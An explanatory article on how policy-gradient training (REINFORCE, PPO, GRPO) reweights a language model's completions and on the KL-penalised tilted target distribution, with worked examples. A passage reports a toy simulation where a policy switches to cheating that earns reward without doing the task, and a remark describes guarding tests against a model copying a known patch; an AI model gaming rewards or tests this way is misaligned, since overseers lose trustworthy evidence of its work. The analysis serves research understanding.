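# How reinforcement learning reweights a language model's outputs, and what target it aims at

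## How does training on a reward differ from training on examples?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given an opening text, called the prompt, it produces a continuation, called the completion, made up of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Developers first train the model to imitate a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions, fix software or decline dangerous requests. They do much of this later training with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a grader scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

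Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and the textbook case looks rather different. A program learning to balance a pole on a moving cart starts from random behaviour and takes many small actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, goes through what changes for a language model. Training starts from a model that is already capable. The prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole completion counts as one action, and one score for that completion ends the episode. (Models that run commands and read the results over many turns are closer to the pole and cart again, though they too often get a single score at the end.)

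### A distribution over completions

At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. All but the smallest of the six models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

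The probability of a whole completion is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a completion y made of the tokens y1 to yT:

πθ(y | x) = πθ(y1 | x) × πθ(y2 | x, y1) × … × πθ(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1)

The θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In his glossary, *Definitions*, Lambert defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over possible completions, so "policy" and "language model" refer to the same thing.

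Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, then a full stop 0.9, then the marker that ends the text 0.8. The completion "Canberra." then has probability 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432. Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying because, as Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, a set of introductory slides, a product of many small probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. A thousand tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 10⁻⁴⁶. Any particular long completion is therefore extremely improbable, even if the model gives every token a high probability. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, that 30% is the sum of the probabilities of a huge number of different correct completions.

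### Examples show a target and scores do not

Supervised training uses existing texts. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss, known as cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that probability. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

Suppose that in the training texts "She poured the" continues with "tea" seven times in ten and with "coffee" the other three. The average loss is lowest when the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3. A model that gave "tea" a probability of 1 would incur an infinite loss the first time "coffee" appeared. The examples therefore determine both which answers are right and how often each should appear, so the dataset displays the distribution that training aims at. Supervised fine-tuning, in which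 developers train on prompts paired with good responses, works the same way, except that only the response tokens count towards the loss.

The drawback of training on examples is that the dataset has to contain what the developers want. Korbak (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model trained to imitate internet text also learns its insults and falsehoods. And for many tasks, it is hard to write the ideal response but fairly easy to recognise a good one. Lambert illustrates this with the example of a backflip, from work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip, but most can say which of two looks better.

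Training on a reward requires only a way to judge completions. The model generates its own completions for a prompt x, each completion y gets a score r(x, y), and the update is meant to raise the model's average score. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a large open model, generated 16 completions per prompt in its main reinforcement learning stage.

The score carries much less information than an example. As Lambert notes, it is a single number for the whole response, arrives only at the end, and gives no target for any individual token. If a 2,000-token proof scores zero, the score doesn't identify which line was wrong or what should have replaced it. The policy gradient method works without per-token targets by raising or lowering the log-probability of whole sampled completions according to how well they scored.

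The average reward also doesn't depend on the proportions of equally scored answers. If a grader gives 1 to both "tea" and "coffee", a model that always produces "tea" earns the same average reward as one that always produces "coffee" or any mixture of the two. The reward therefore has no counterpart to the seven-to-three split. Unlike supervised training, training on a reward depends on what the starting model generates, because only those completions get scored.

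### Where the score comes from

In the pole-and-cart setting, the reward is a fixed part of the environment. Developers of language models have to build the reward themselves, which they do in three main ways.

A reward model is a network trained on comparisons. People, or other AI systems, pick the better of two completions for the same prompt, and the network learns to output numbers that predict those choices. Reinforcement learning that uses these numbers as the reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

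A verifier is a program that marks a completion right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. In mathematics it can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it can run tests. Training on these marks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). One of the specialist models behind Nemotron 3 Ultra learned software engineering this way. It worked through a code repository over many turns and produced a patch, which the verifier marked 1 or 0 by running hidden tests. NVIDIA had to delete later versions of the code from the repository because a model could otherwise have found the correct patch in them and passed without fixing anything.

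A grading model is a language model that judges another model's output against written criteria, called a rubric. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the grader reads a question, a response and one criterion, and predicts whether the response meets it. A formula then combines the verdicts on all the criteria into one number. This extends scoring to tasks with no checkable answer, at a price that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) spells out: the training now depends heavily on how good the grader is. (Researchers often call a grading model a "verifier" too, which is confusing. A program that runs tests and a language model with opinions about an essay fail in quite different ways.)

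The training algorithm receives the reward as a number, and the same mathematics applies whether that number is based on a person's taste, a unit test or a rubric. Developers can also add bonuses or penalties for style or length to the number.

### The usual order of training

Pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate a huge text collection, comes first and takes most of the computing power. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion carefully chosen ones in a phase called mid-training. All training after that is called post-training.

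OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for post-training in 2022. By Lambert's account, it used supervised fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model built from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning against that model on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe that Lambert and colleagues published in 2024, used about a million examples for fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on only about 10,000 prompts. The RLVR figure is not quite comparable to the others, because reinforcement learning can draw many new completions from each prompt.

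Supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't have to. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, with no supervised fine-tuning first. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the full R1 recipe that followed as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on filtered outputs, then reinforcement learning again. In November 2026 the K2 Team put supervised fine-tuning last. It trained five copies of the mid-trained flagship model by reinforcement learning on different kinds of task, merged their weights, and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations to repair the remaining gaps.

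Recent models mostly learn from more than one kind of reward. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with a rubric reward, for which the model graded its own outputs. NVIDIA trained the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) with RLVR in many environments at once, then used RLHF with a generative reward model (one that writes out its judgement) to improve chat. The training guide for NVIDIA's larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) lists RLVR, RLHF and distillation from specialist teachers. These developers publish their methods, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details, so outsiders can't say with confidence what mixture those models are trained on.

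In the version of distillation that spread during 2026, the model being trained writes a completion, and a specialist teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every token. Those probabilities give the model an explicit target distribution, but the teachers mostly got their distributions from reinforcement learning, so the target still comes largely from training on a reward.

### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

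Reinforcement learning starts from an existing model, written π0, whatever stage of training it is used in. Developers often keep a frozen copy of π0, called the reference model, while training changes the working copy, πθ. Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter summary from the publisher of Lambert's book, describes the usual loop. The working copy produces a completion, the reward model scores it, and the frozen copy computes how probable the same text was before training. Comparing the two copies requires ways of measuring a distribution.

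Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The sum runs over all completions y. If "tea" and "coffee" from the earlier example are the only possible completions, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 the entropy is 0.325, and at 1 and 0 it is zero. Entropy can collapse during training. This happened when the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model late in mid-training, and the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

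The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over samples from the first:

KL(πθ ‖ π0) = Σ πθ(y) log( πθ(y) / π0(y) )

Say the starting model gave "tea" and "coffee" 0.5 each, and training has moved them to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

KL(πθ ‖ π0) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

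The result is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on which distribution is used for the average. Averaging over the starting model instead gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511.

If training removes "coffee" altogether, KL(πθ ‖ π0) is only ln 2, or about 0.693, while KL(π0 ‖ πθ) is infinite. Training can therefore eliminate a completion that was likely under the reference model while increasing KL(πθ ‖ π0) by a limited amount. The increase is much larger when training moves probability onto a completion that was nearly impossible under the reference model. Real models have too many possible completions to sum over, so developers estimate KL(πθ ‖ π0) by averaging the log-ratio over completions that the working copy has generated.

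Both kinds of training involve KL divergence. Supervised training minimises cross-entropy on a dataset, which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model's, because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. The divergence therefore measures how far the model still is from its target. In reward training, developers commonly subtract β × KL(πθ ‖ π0) from the reward, where β is a number they choose, and this divergence measures how far the model πθ has moved from its starting point π0.

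Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled completions solves. If each completion independently solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@100. Another model, which solves every problem one time in ten, scores 10% at pass@1 but over 99.9% at pass@100. Which model is better depends on whether someone will draw a hundred samples and can identify a correct one.

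### What fixes the target?

A developer who trains on a reward supplies a way of scoring outputs, a starting model and perhaps a value for β, but not the distribution the model will end up with, or even a sample from it. Training still leads to a particular distribution. For example, a model that began by offering "tea" and "coffee" equally often will finish with some split between them, even if the grader scored both equally. Korbak argues that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching, the family of methods that train a model towards a stated target distribution. If that is right, training on a reward also has a target distribution, and it should be possible to write it down.

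## How does a policy gradient move probability between completions?

Training changes a model's output distribution through many small parameter updates. Williams (1992) worked out the rule behind these updates for small neural networks in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and called it REINFORCE. PPO and GRPO, which are widely used to train language models, descend from it.

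### The REINFORCE update

For a single prompt x, the model's average reward is

J(θ) = Σ πθ(y | x) r(x, y)

with the sum running over all completions y. Training should change θ in whichever direction raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Only the probabilities depend on θ, because the grader gives a text the same score however likely the model was to write it. So

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇πθ(y | x)

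This is no use as it stands, since nobody can sum over every possible text. The way out is an identity from school calculus. The derivative of log f is f′/f, so ∇πθ = πθ ∇log πθ, and

∇J = Σ πθ(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log πθ(y | x)

The right-hand side is now an average over completions that the model generates, so a developer can estimate it by drawing a few completions, scoring them and averaging r ∇log πθ over the batch. For each completion, ∇log πθ is the direction in parameter space that makes that completion more likely, and the reward sets how far to move. The formula never differentiates the reward, so any kind of grader will work. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of RLVR, starts from the same expression and adds a baseline and a KL penalty, as most practical versions do.

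Suppose a grader hands out marks between 7 and 9. Every completion in the batch then gets a push upwards, the poor ones included. A completion marked 7 loses ground only if enough 9s turn up to push harder. That works out correctly on average, but a single batch can easily move the model the wrong way. Developers therefore subtract a baseline b(x) from the reward, and the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged:

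Σ πθ(y | x) b(x) ∇log πθ(y | x) = b(x) Σ ∇πθ(y | x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the gradient of their sum is zero. The proof requires b(x) to be independent of the completion the model sampled. Williams admitted that his theory gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another, though in experiments a baseline that tracked recent rewards could speed up learning greatly.

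The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. With a baseline of 8, marks of 7 and 9 become −1 and +1, so the poorer completion becomes less likely. An advantage measures only whether a completion beat the average. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a defect, because a wrong answer can earn a positive advantage if the other answers were worse. *RLP* (2025) defends it with a four-option example in which every reward starts out negative. The least bad options still become more likely, which raises the average reward.

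### One score for every token

The probability of a completion is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update for one completion is

advantage × Σ ∇log πθ(yt | x, y1, …, yt−1)

The same advantage multiplies the term for every token, so if a proof passes despite a mistaken line in the middle, the update makes that line more likely too. Averaging eventually corrects this, but it takes many samples. Proofs containing the mistake presumably pass less often than proofs that continue differently from the same point, so on average the updates make the mistake less likely. Williams found the version with a single reward at the end of an episode especially slow, and blamed this on spreading credit uniformly. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, developers can instead score the intermediate steps, but then they need a grader that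 can judge a step.

How far an update moves a token's probability depends on how probable the token already was, as well as on the advantage. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) calculates the change that one update makes for a token the model has just drawn. If the token already had a probability of 0.99, the change is on the order of 0.0001 times the learning rate (the number that scales every step) times the advantage. If the model was split evenly between two tokens, the change is 0.25 times the same product. Most tokens in a long completion were nearly certain given the text before them, so their probabilities hardly move, and the update mainly affects the points where the model had more than one likely next token.

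### Four completions

Suppose a prompt has only four possible completions, A, B, C and D. The model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and the grader gives them rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. The average reward is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41.

Suppose also that the model stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each completion, and that softmax turns the four logits into probabilities. When the model draws a completion with advantage a, the update raises that completion's own logit by a × (1 − its probability) and changes every other logit by −a × (that other completion's probability). Averaged over all the completions the model might draw, the push on each logit comes to

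push = probability × (reward − average reward)

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) derives this formula for a mixture of fixed behaviours, and it also holds for single completions. The table applies the formula, and its last two columns give the probabilities after one step with a learning rate of 1, first for the plain gradient and then for an idealised alternative called the replicator.

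| Completion | Start | Reward | Advantage | Expected push | After plain step | After replicator step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.246 | 0.503 | 0.346 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.177 | 0.384 | 0.470 |
| C | 0.09 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.141 |
| D | 0.01 | 2 | 1.59 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.043 |

D is the best completion by a wide margin, but it gets the smallest positive push because the model rarely draws it. When the model does draw D, its logit rises by about 1.57, more than any other completion's would, but that happens once in a hundred draws. With 16 completions per prompt, the number NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, D would appear in about 15% of batches. In the other 85%, its logit rises only through a small side effect of the penalties on A.

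D's probability rises from 1% to about 1.1%, mostly because A's probability falls, not because of D's own merits. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so D gets a share of what A loses.

### The replicator form

Biologists and game theorists have long used a simpler rule for how a population changes under selection. In the replicator equation, which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, set beside the policy gradient, each type grows at a rate equal to its advantage:

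rate of change of πi = πi × (ri − average reward)

Two types of completion with the same advantage grow by the same percentage, even if one starts at 1% and the other at 30%. The update to each type's logit is its advantage, not multiplied by the type's probability. After one such step, D's probability more than quadruples, to 4.3%.

The two rules also treat ties differently. B and C have equal rewards, and B starts out 3.33 times as likely as C. A replicator step leaves that ratio unchanged, while the plain gradient step raises it to 3.77 because B is sampled more often and so reinforced more. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the plain gradient, among completions tied for the highest reward, whichever starts out more likely keeps gaining probability relative to the others.

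The difference grows as training goes on. If we solve the equations for these four completions, treating the steps as continuous, the plain gradient takes B to about 95% while D falls back to roughly 0.55%. D then recovers because its reward is still twice that of B and C, but it draws level with B only after the equivalent of about 220 steps at a learning rate of 1, compared with 3.4 under the replicator equation. A developer who stopped after 100 steps would get a model that almost always answers B. Even with exact gradients and a perfect grader, a run can appear to have converged for a long time while its best completion has a very low probability.

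Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, simulated a case like this in a 2026 post. One action represented doing a task properly, which succeeded 80% of the time, and another represented cheating, which always earned the reward without completing the task. When cheating started out rare enough, the policy first learned to do the task properly, then switched to cheating with enough further training. Geodesic acknowledges that the simulation is a toy. It has three actions, while a language model has an astronomical number of possible completions.

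Training on sampled completions resembles the plain gradient. The probability in front of the advantage is simply the frequency with which the model draws a completion. Getting the replicator rule out of samples would mean dividing each push by that probability, and D's advantage of 1.59 would become a push of 159 on the rare occasions when D appeared. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, trace the higher variance of a replicator-style algorithm to exactly this division. There is another route. As Barzdukas and colleagues point out, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes and not by how much the parameters do, gives the replicator equation exactly. Ordinary optimisers don't do this. (Adam, a standard choice, rescales the step for each parameter separately,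 which matches neither rule.)

Everything so far describes the average update, but the result of an actual run also depends on which completions it happens to sample. Williams discusses a two-action learner with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. Its average update always moves it towards the better action, yet it has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. In Geodesic's simulations, twenty runs started from the same point, with two equally good actions equally likely, and ended with very different probabilities for the two actions. Larger batches with a lower learning rate reduced the spread.

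### Shared parameters

No language model has a separate logit for each completion. It has one set of parameters, which produces every token of every completion for every prompt, so an update based on one completion also changes the probabilities of completions that the model never drew. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives the size of the effect for a small step. After an update on completion y, the log-probability of some other completion y′ changes by approximately

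learning rate × advantage of y × (∇log πθ(y) · ∇log πθ(y′))

The last factor is the dot product of the two gradients, which serves as a measure of how similar y and y′ are for this network. Reinforcing y also raises the probability of y′ when the dot product is large and positive, and leaves it unchanged when the dot product is zero. y′ can be a completion of a different prompt. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) does the same calculation token by token.

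This means that the change in D's probability depends a good deal on how closely D resembles the other completions, an effect the table doesn't show. If D is a tidier version of B and shares most of its tokens, D's probability will rise along with B's, even in batches where D doesn't appear. If D begins the same way as A, penalties on A will lower D's probability too.

The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They first fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, about half the time each. Each question began with one of two labels. Alice answered correctly under the first label and refused under the second, and Bob did the opposite. They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions with the first label, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every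 time, and its accuracy under the first label rose from 40% to 63%. Under the second label, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model answered as Alice there too and refused.

The reweighting account predicted the result well under the trained label, and an account with separate logits for each prompt would not have predicted the collapse under the other label. The result also held in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. But the researchers had built the model so that a single name near the start of the answer determined everything after it. In an ordinary model, competing behaviours are harder to identify and probably overlap.

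### Clipping in PPO

Generating completions takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch. But after the first step, the batch comes from a slightly outdated model, and the REINFORCE formula no longer strictly applies. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) dealt with this by tracking, for every token, the ratio ρ of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the batch. In the code that Lambert prints, the core of the loss is one line that multiplies this ratio by the negative of the advantage.

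Maximising ρ × advantage without any restraint would push the ratio as far as it would go. PPO maximises the following instead:

average of min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

The clip function holds the ratio ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises as ρ increases from 1 to 1.2. Beyond 1.2 the objective is flat, so the token contributes no further gradient from this batch. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient disappears once ρ falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when a token has moved the wrong way, for example when updates from other tokens have raised ρ to 1.3 for a token with a negative advantage. The objective then uses the unclipped term, so the gradient can still lower that token's probability.

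At the start of each batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. If a developer takes one step per batch, PPO's clipped update is therefore the plain policy gradient, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) notes, and the four-completion arithmetic still applies. With several steps per batch, clipping puts rare tokens at a further disadvantage. The update stops raising a good token's probability at 0.72 if it started at 0.60, but at 0.012 if it started at 0.01.

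Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling the scores so that the initial random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The variant that clipped at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The variant with no clipping or other restraint averaged −0.39, mostly because it scored very badly on one task. These were small networks moving simulated limbs, so we can't infer much about language models from the exact numbers, but taking many unrestrained steps on old data is a general danger.

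Clipping limits how far the model moves from the one that generated the current batch. The next batch comes from the updated model and the limit resets, so the changes can add up without bound. A separate term, the KL penalty, is meant to keep the model near the starting model.

### Group-normalised advantages in GRPO

PPO usually gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. For a large language model the critic takes up a lot of memory and computing power. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, which does without one. The model generates a group of completions for the same prompt, and each completion's advantage is

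(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight completions are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct completion gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two large positive advantages and the six small negative ones sum to exactly zero.

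The group mean includes the reward of the completion it is a baseline for, which breaks the condition in the proof above. The mean of the other seven rewards meets that condition, and subtracting the mean of all eight gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the mean of the other seven gives. So the only effect is a slightly smaller step.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a more substantial change, because it alters how much each prompt counts. If only one completion in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Rare successes on hard problems therefore get more weight, which partly offsets D's disadvantage. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work this out for a model with just two outcomes, right and wrong. At a success rate of 1%, the plain gradient shifts probability towards the right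 answer about 640 times more slowly than at a success rate of 50%. With GRPO's division, the factor is about 130. This brings GRPO closer to the replicator form, but the probability of rare successes still grows slowly.

If all eight completions get the same score, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no gradient. This happens whether the model solved the problem eight times or failed eight times. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such groups are common in practice. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses a run with groups of eight in which the outcomes clustered at zero and eight successes. The share of groups with no successes levelled off at about 24% after 200 steps, so the model was generating roughly a quarter of its completions on problems from which it learned nothing directly. It could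 still improve on those problems through updates from other problems, because the parameters are shared.

### Where the probability of a penalised completion goes

A negative advantage lowers one completion's probability, and the lost probability goes to the other completions. Under softmax, the penalty raises each other completion's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the likely ones gain most, whether or not they are good.

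Suppose the model draws A once, and the update uses A's advantage of −0.41 and a learning rate of 1. A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.535. Of the 6.5 percentage points A loses, B gets 5.6, C gets 0.8 and D gets less than 0.1. B gets 87% of the lost probability, although it had only 75% of the probability outside A before the update. This does little harm, because B is a decent answer.

Now suppose the model had drawn C, the grader had failed it, and its advantage was −1. C falls from 0.09 to 0.023. A, already the most likely, rises from 0.60 to 0.708, gaining more than C lost. B drops from 0.30 to 0.262 and D from 0.010 to 0.0065, although neither was penalised, because the penalty raises A's logit much more than theirs and the probabilities must still sum to 1. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that this happens in softmax models and call it the squeezing effect, a term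 from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland. The effect is strongest when the penalised option is unlikely and another option already dominates.

The same thing happens at each token, where language models apply softmax. A completion of several thousand tokens usually contains some unlikely ones. If the completion fails, each of them gets the same penalty, and probability at those positions moves towards the tokens that were already likely.

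RRV and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from nearly the same mathematics. They consider a model that gives substantial probability to several continuations, each of which starts a different way to solve the problem. Penalising one of these moves most of its probability to the other likely continuations, so a failure with one method leads the model to try another. Whether negative updates help therefore depends on which continuations were already likely. They work well if the other likely continuations are good, but if only one continuation is likely, they make it more dominant.

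### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

The simplest way to train on a reward looks like supervised learning. Developers generate completions, discard the ones that fail, and fine-tune the model on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* places this method in a common framework with PPO and GRPO. In the REINFORCE formula, this means giving each kept completion a weight of 1 and each discarded one a weight of 0, with a baseline of zero.

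Ignoring the failures gives the same first step, on average, as penalizing them, because baselines don't affect the average gradient. If a verifier fails A and passes B, C and D, the expected pushes are −0.24, 0.18, 0.054 and 0.006. A goes down even though no update ever used it, because raising the others leaves less probability for it. Ignoring the failures adds more noise when most completions pass, since nearly every sample then gets the same upward push and little of the signal distinguishes right from wrong.

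RRV and colleagues include STaR, a well-known method of this kind, in their comparisons. They fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model on its own correct solutions to school-level word problems, then tested it on six harder sets of mathematics problems. Average pass@1 rose from 11.1% to 13.0%, while pass@64 stayed at 46.3%. They suspect that the kept solutions were too similar.

The effects of filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient start to differ after the first step. In filtered fine-tuning, developers usually train on the same kept completions several times, which moves the model towards the proportions in that set. Here those are 75% B, 22.5% C and 2.5% D, the same relative odds the three had at the start. A policy gradient with the same pass-or-fail rewards draws new completions after every update, and each update raises the odds of B, the most likely of the three, relative to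 C and D.

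## Which distribution would the training reach if it worked perfectly?

Filtered fine-tuning and a policy gradient can produce different proportions of B, C and D, so neither outcome settles which distribution the training was aiming at. To find that distribution, we can imagine a developer with unlimited samples, unlimited training time and a network that can represent any distribution over completions. The result then depends only on the objective, not the algorithm, and we can derive it mathematically.

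### With no penalty

The average reward weights each completion's reward by its probability, so it is highest when all the probability is on completions with the highest reward. In the four-completion example, D has a reward of 2 and the others have rewards of at most 1. Any probability left on A, B or C lowers the average, so the optimum is to produce D every time. The starting probabilities don't affect this optimum, which would be the same even if the model had begun by producing D one time in a billion.

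A reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so it will rarely give two completions exactly the same top score. For most prompts, the unpenalised optimum is therefore a single text. A perfectly trained model asked for a poem about autumn would write exactly the same poem every time.

Pass-or-fail rewards have the same problem as the "tea" and "coffee" example. If a verifier fails A and passes B, C and D, any mixture of the three has an average reward of 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy, because the objective has the same value for infinitely many distributions. Which one training reaches then depends on incidental details of the algorithm. The replicator rule keeps B, C and D in their starting proportions. In the model of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse, the passing type of completion that starts out most likely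 ends up with all the probability.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the objective for a single prompt becomes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

We want the π that makes J as large as possible while its probabilities still sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a compact derivation using a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. Add λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective, differentiate with respect to the probability of one completion y, and set the result to zero:

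r(y) − β log( π(y) / π0(y) ) − β + λ = 0

Divide by β and rearrange:

log π(y) = log π0(y) + r(y)/β + c

The constant c = λ/β − 1 is the same for every completion. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, and c becomes whatever factor makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is the tilted distribution. (Physicists know the same form as a Gibbs distribution.) It takes the starting model, multiplies each completion's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescales. For the four completions it gives:

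| Completion | Reward | Start | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.346 | 0.012 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.470 | 0.317 |
| C | 1 | 0.09 | 0.141 | 0.095 |
| D | 2 | 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.577 |
| Average reward | | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| KL divergence from start | | 0 | 0.15 | 2.31 |

B and C earn the same reward, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, and B stays 3.33 times as likely as C at every β. D's probability relative to B's rises by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 54.6 at β = 0.25. D and B are equally likely at a β of about 0.29. At β = 0.1, D has 99.8% of the probability, and the target is close to the unpenalised optimum.

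To check that this is the best distribution, we can compute a net reward for each completion, r − β log(π*/π0), which subtracts a penalty if the completion became more likely and adds a bonus if it became less likely. At β = 1, D has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.45 for being 4.3 times as likely as before, so its net reward is 0.55. A has a reward of 0 and a bonus of 0.55, which gives the same net reward. B and C also have a net reward of 0.55, so shifting a little probability from one completion to another gains nothing.

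*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also points out that each tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the starting model of any distribution with the same average reward. For example, always producing B has an average reward of 1 and a divergence of 1.20. The tilted distribution with the same average reward, at a β of about 0.49, has a divergence of 0.61.

### Maximising reward as matching a distribution

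The penalised objective has a second form, which follows in two lines. Take the KL divergence of any distribution π from the target π*, and substitute log π* = log π0 + r/β − log Z:

KL(π ‖ π*) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) ) − (1/β) Σ π(y) r(y) + log Z

The first two terms on the right are −J(π)/β, so

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Because Z doesn't depend on π, raising the penalised reward is the same as reducing the divergence from π*, and the penalised reward is highest when that divergence is zero. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues proved this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). Tan and Hong restate this result in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025), where a model's penalised reward falls short of the best possible by exactly β times its divergence from the target. At β = 0.25, the starting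 model's penalised reward is 0.41 and the target's is 0.986. The difference of 0.576 is 0.25 times the starting model's divergence from the target, which is 2.31.

The penalty measures how far the model has moved from π0, whereas KL(π ‖ π*) measures how far it still has to go.

The identity also holds for a network that cannot represent π* exactly. The optimum for such a network is the distribution with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*) among those it can represent. This distribution may be quite different from π*, and the difference depends a lot on the direction of the divergence.

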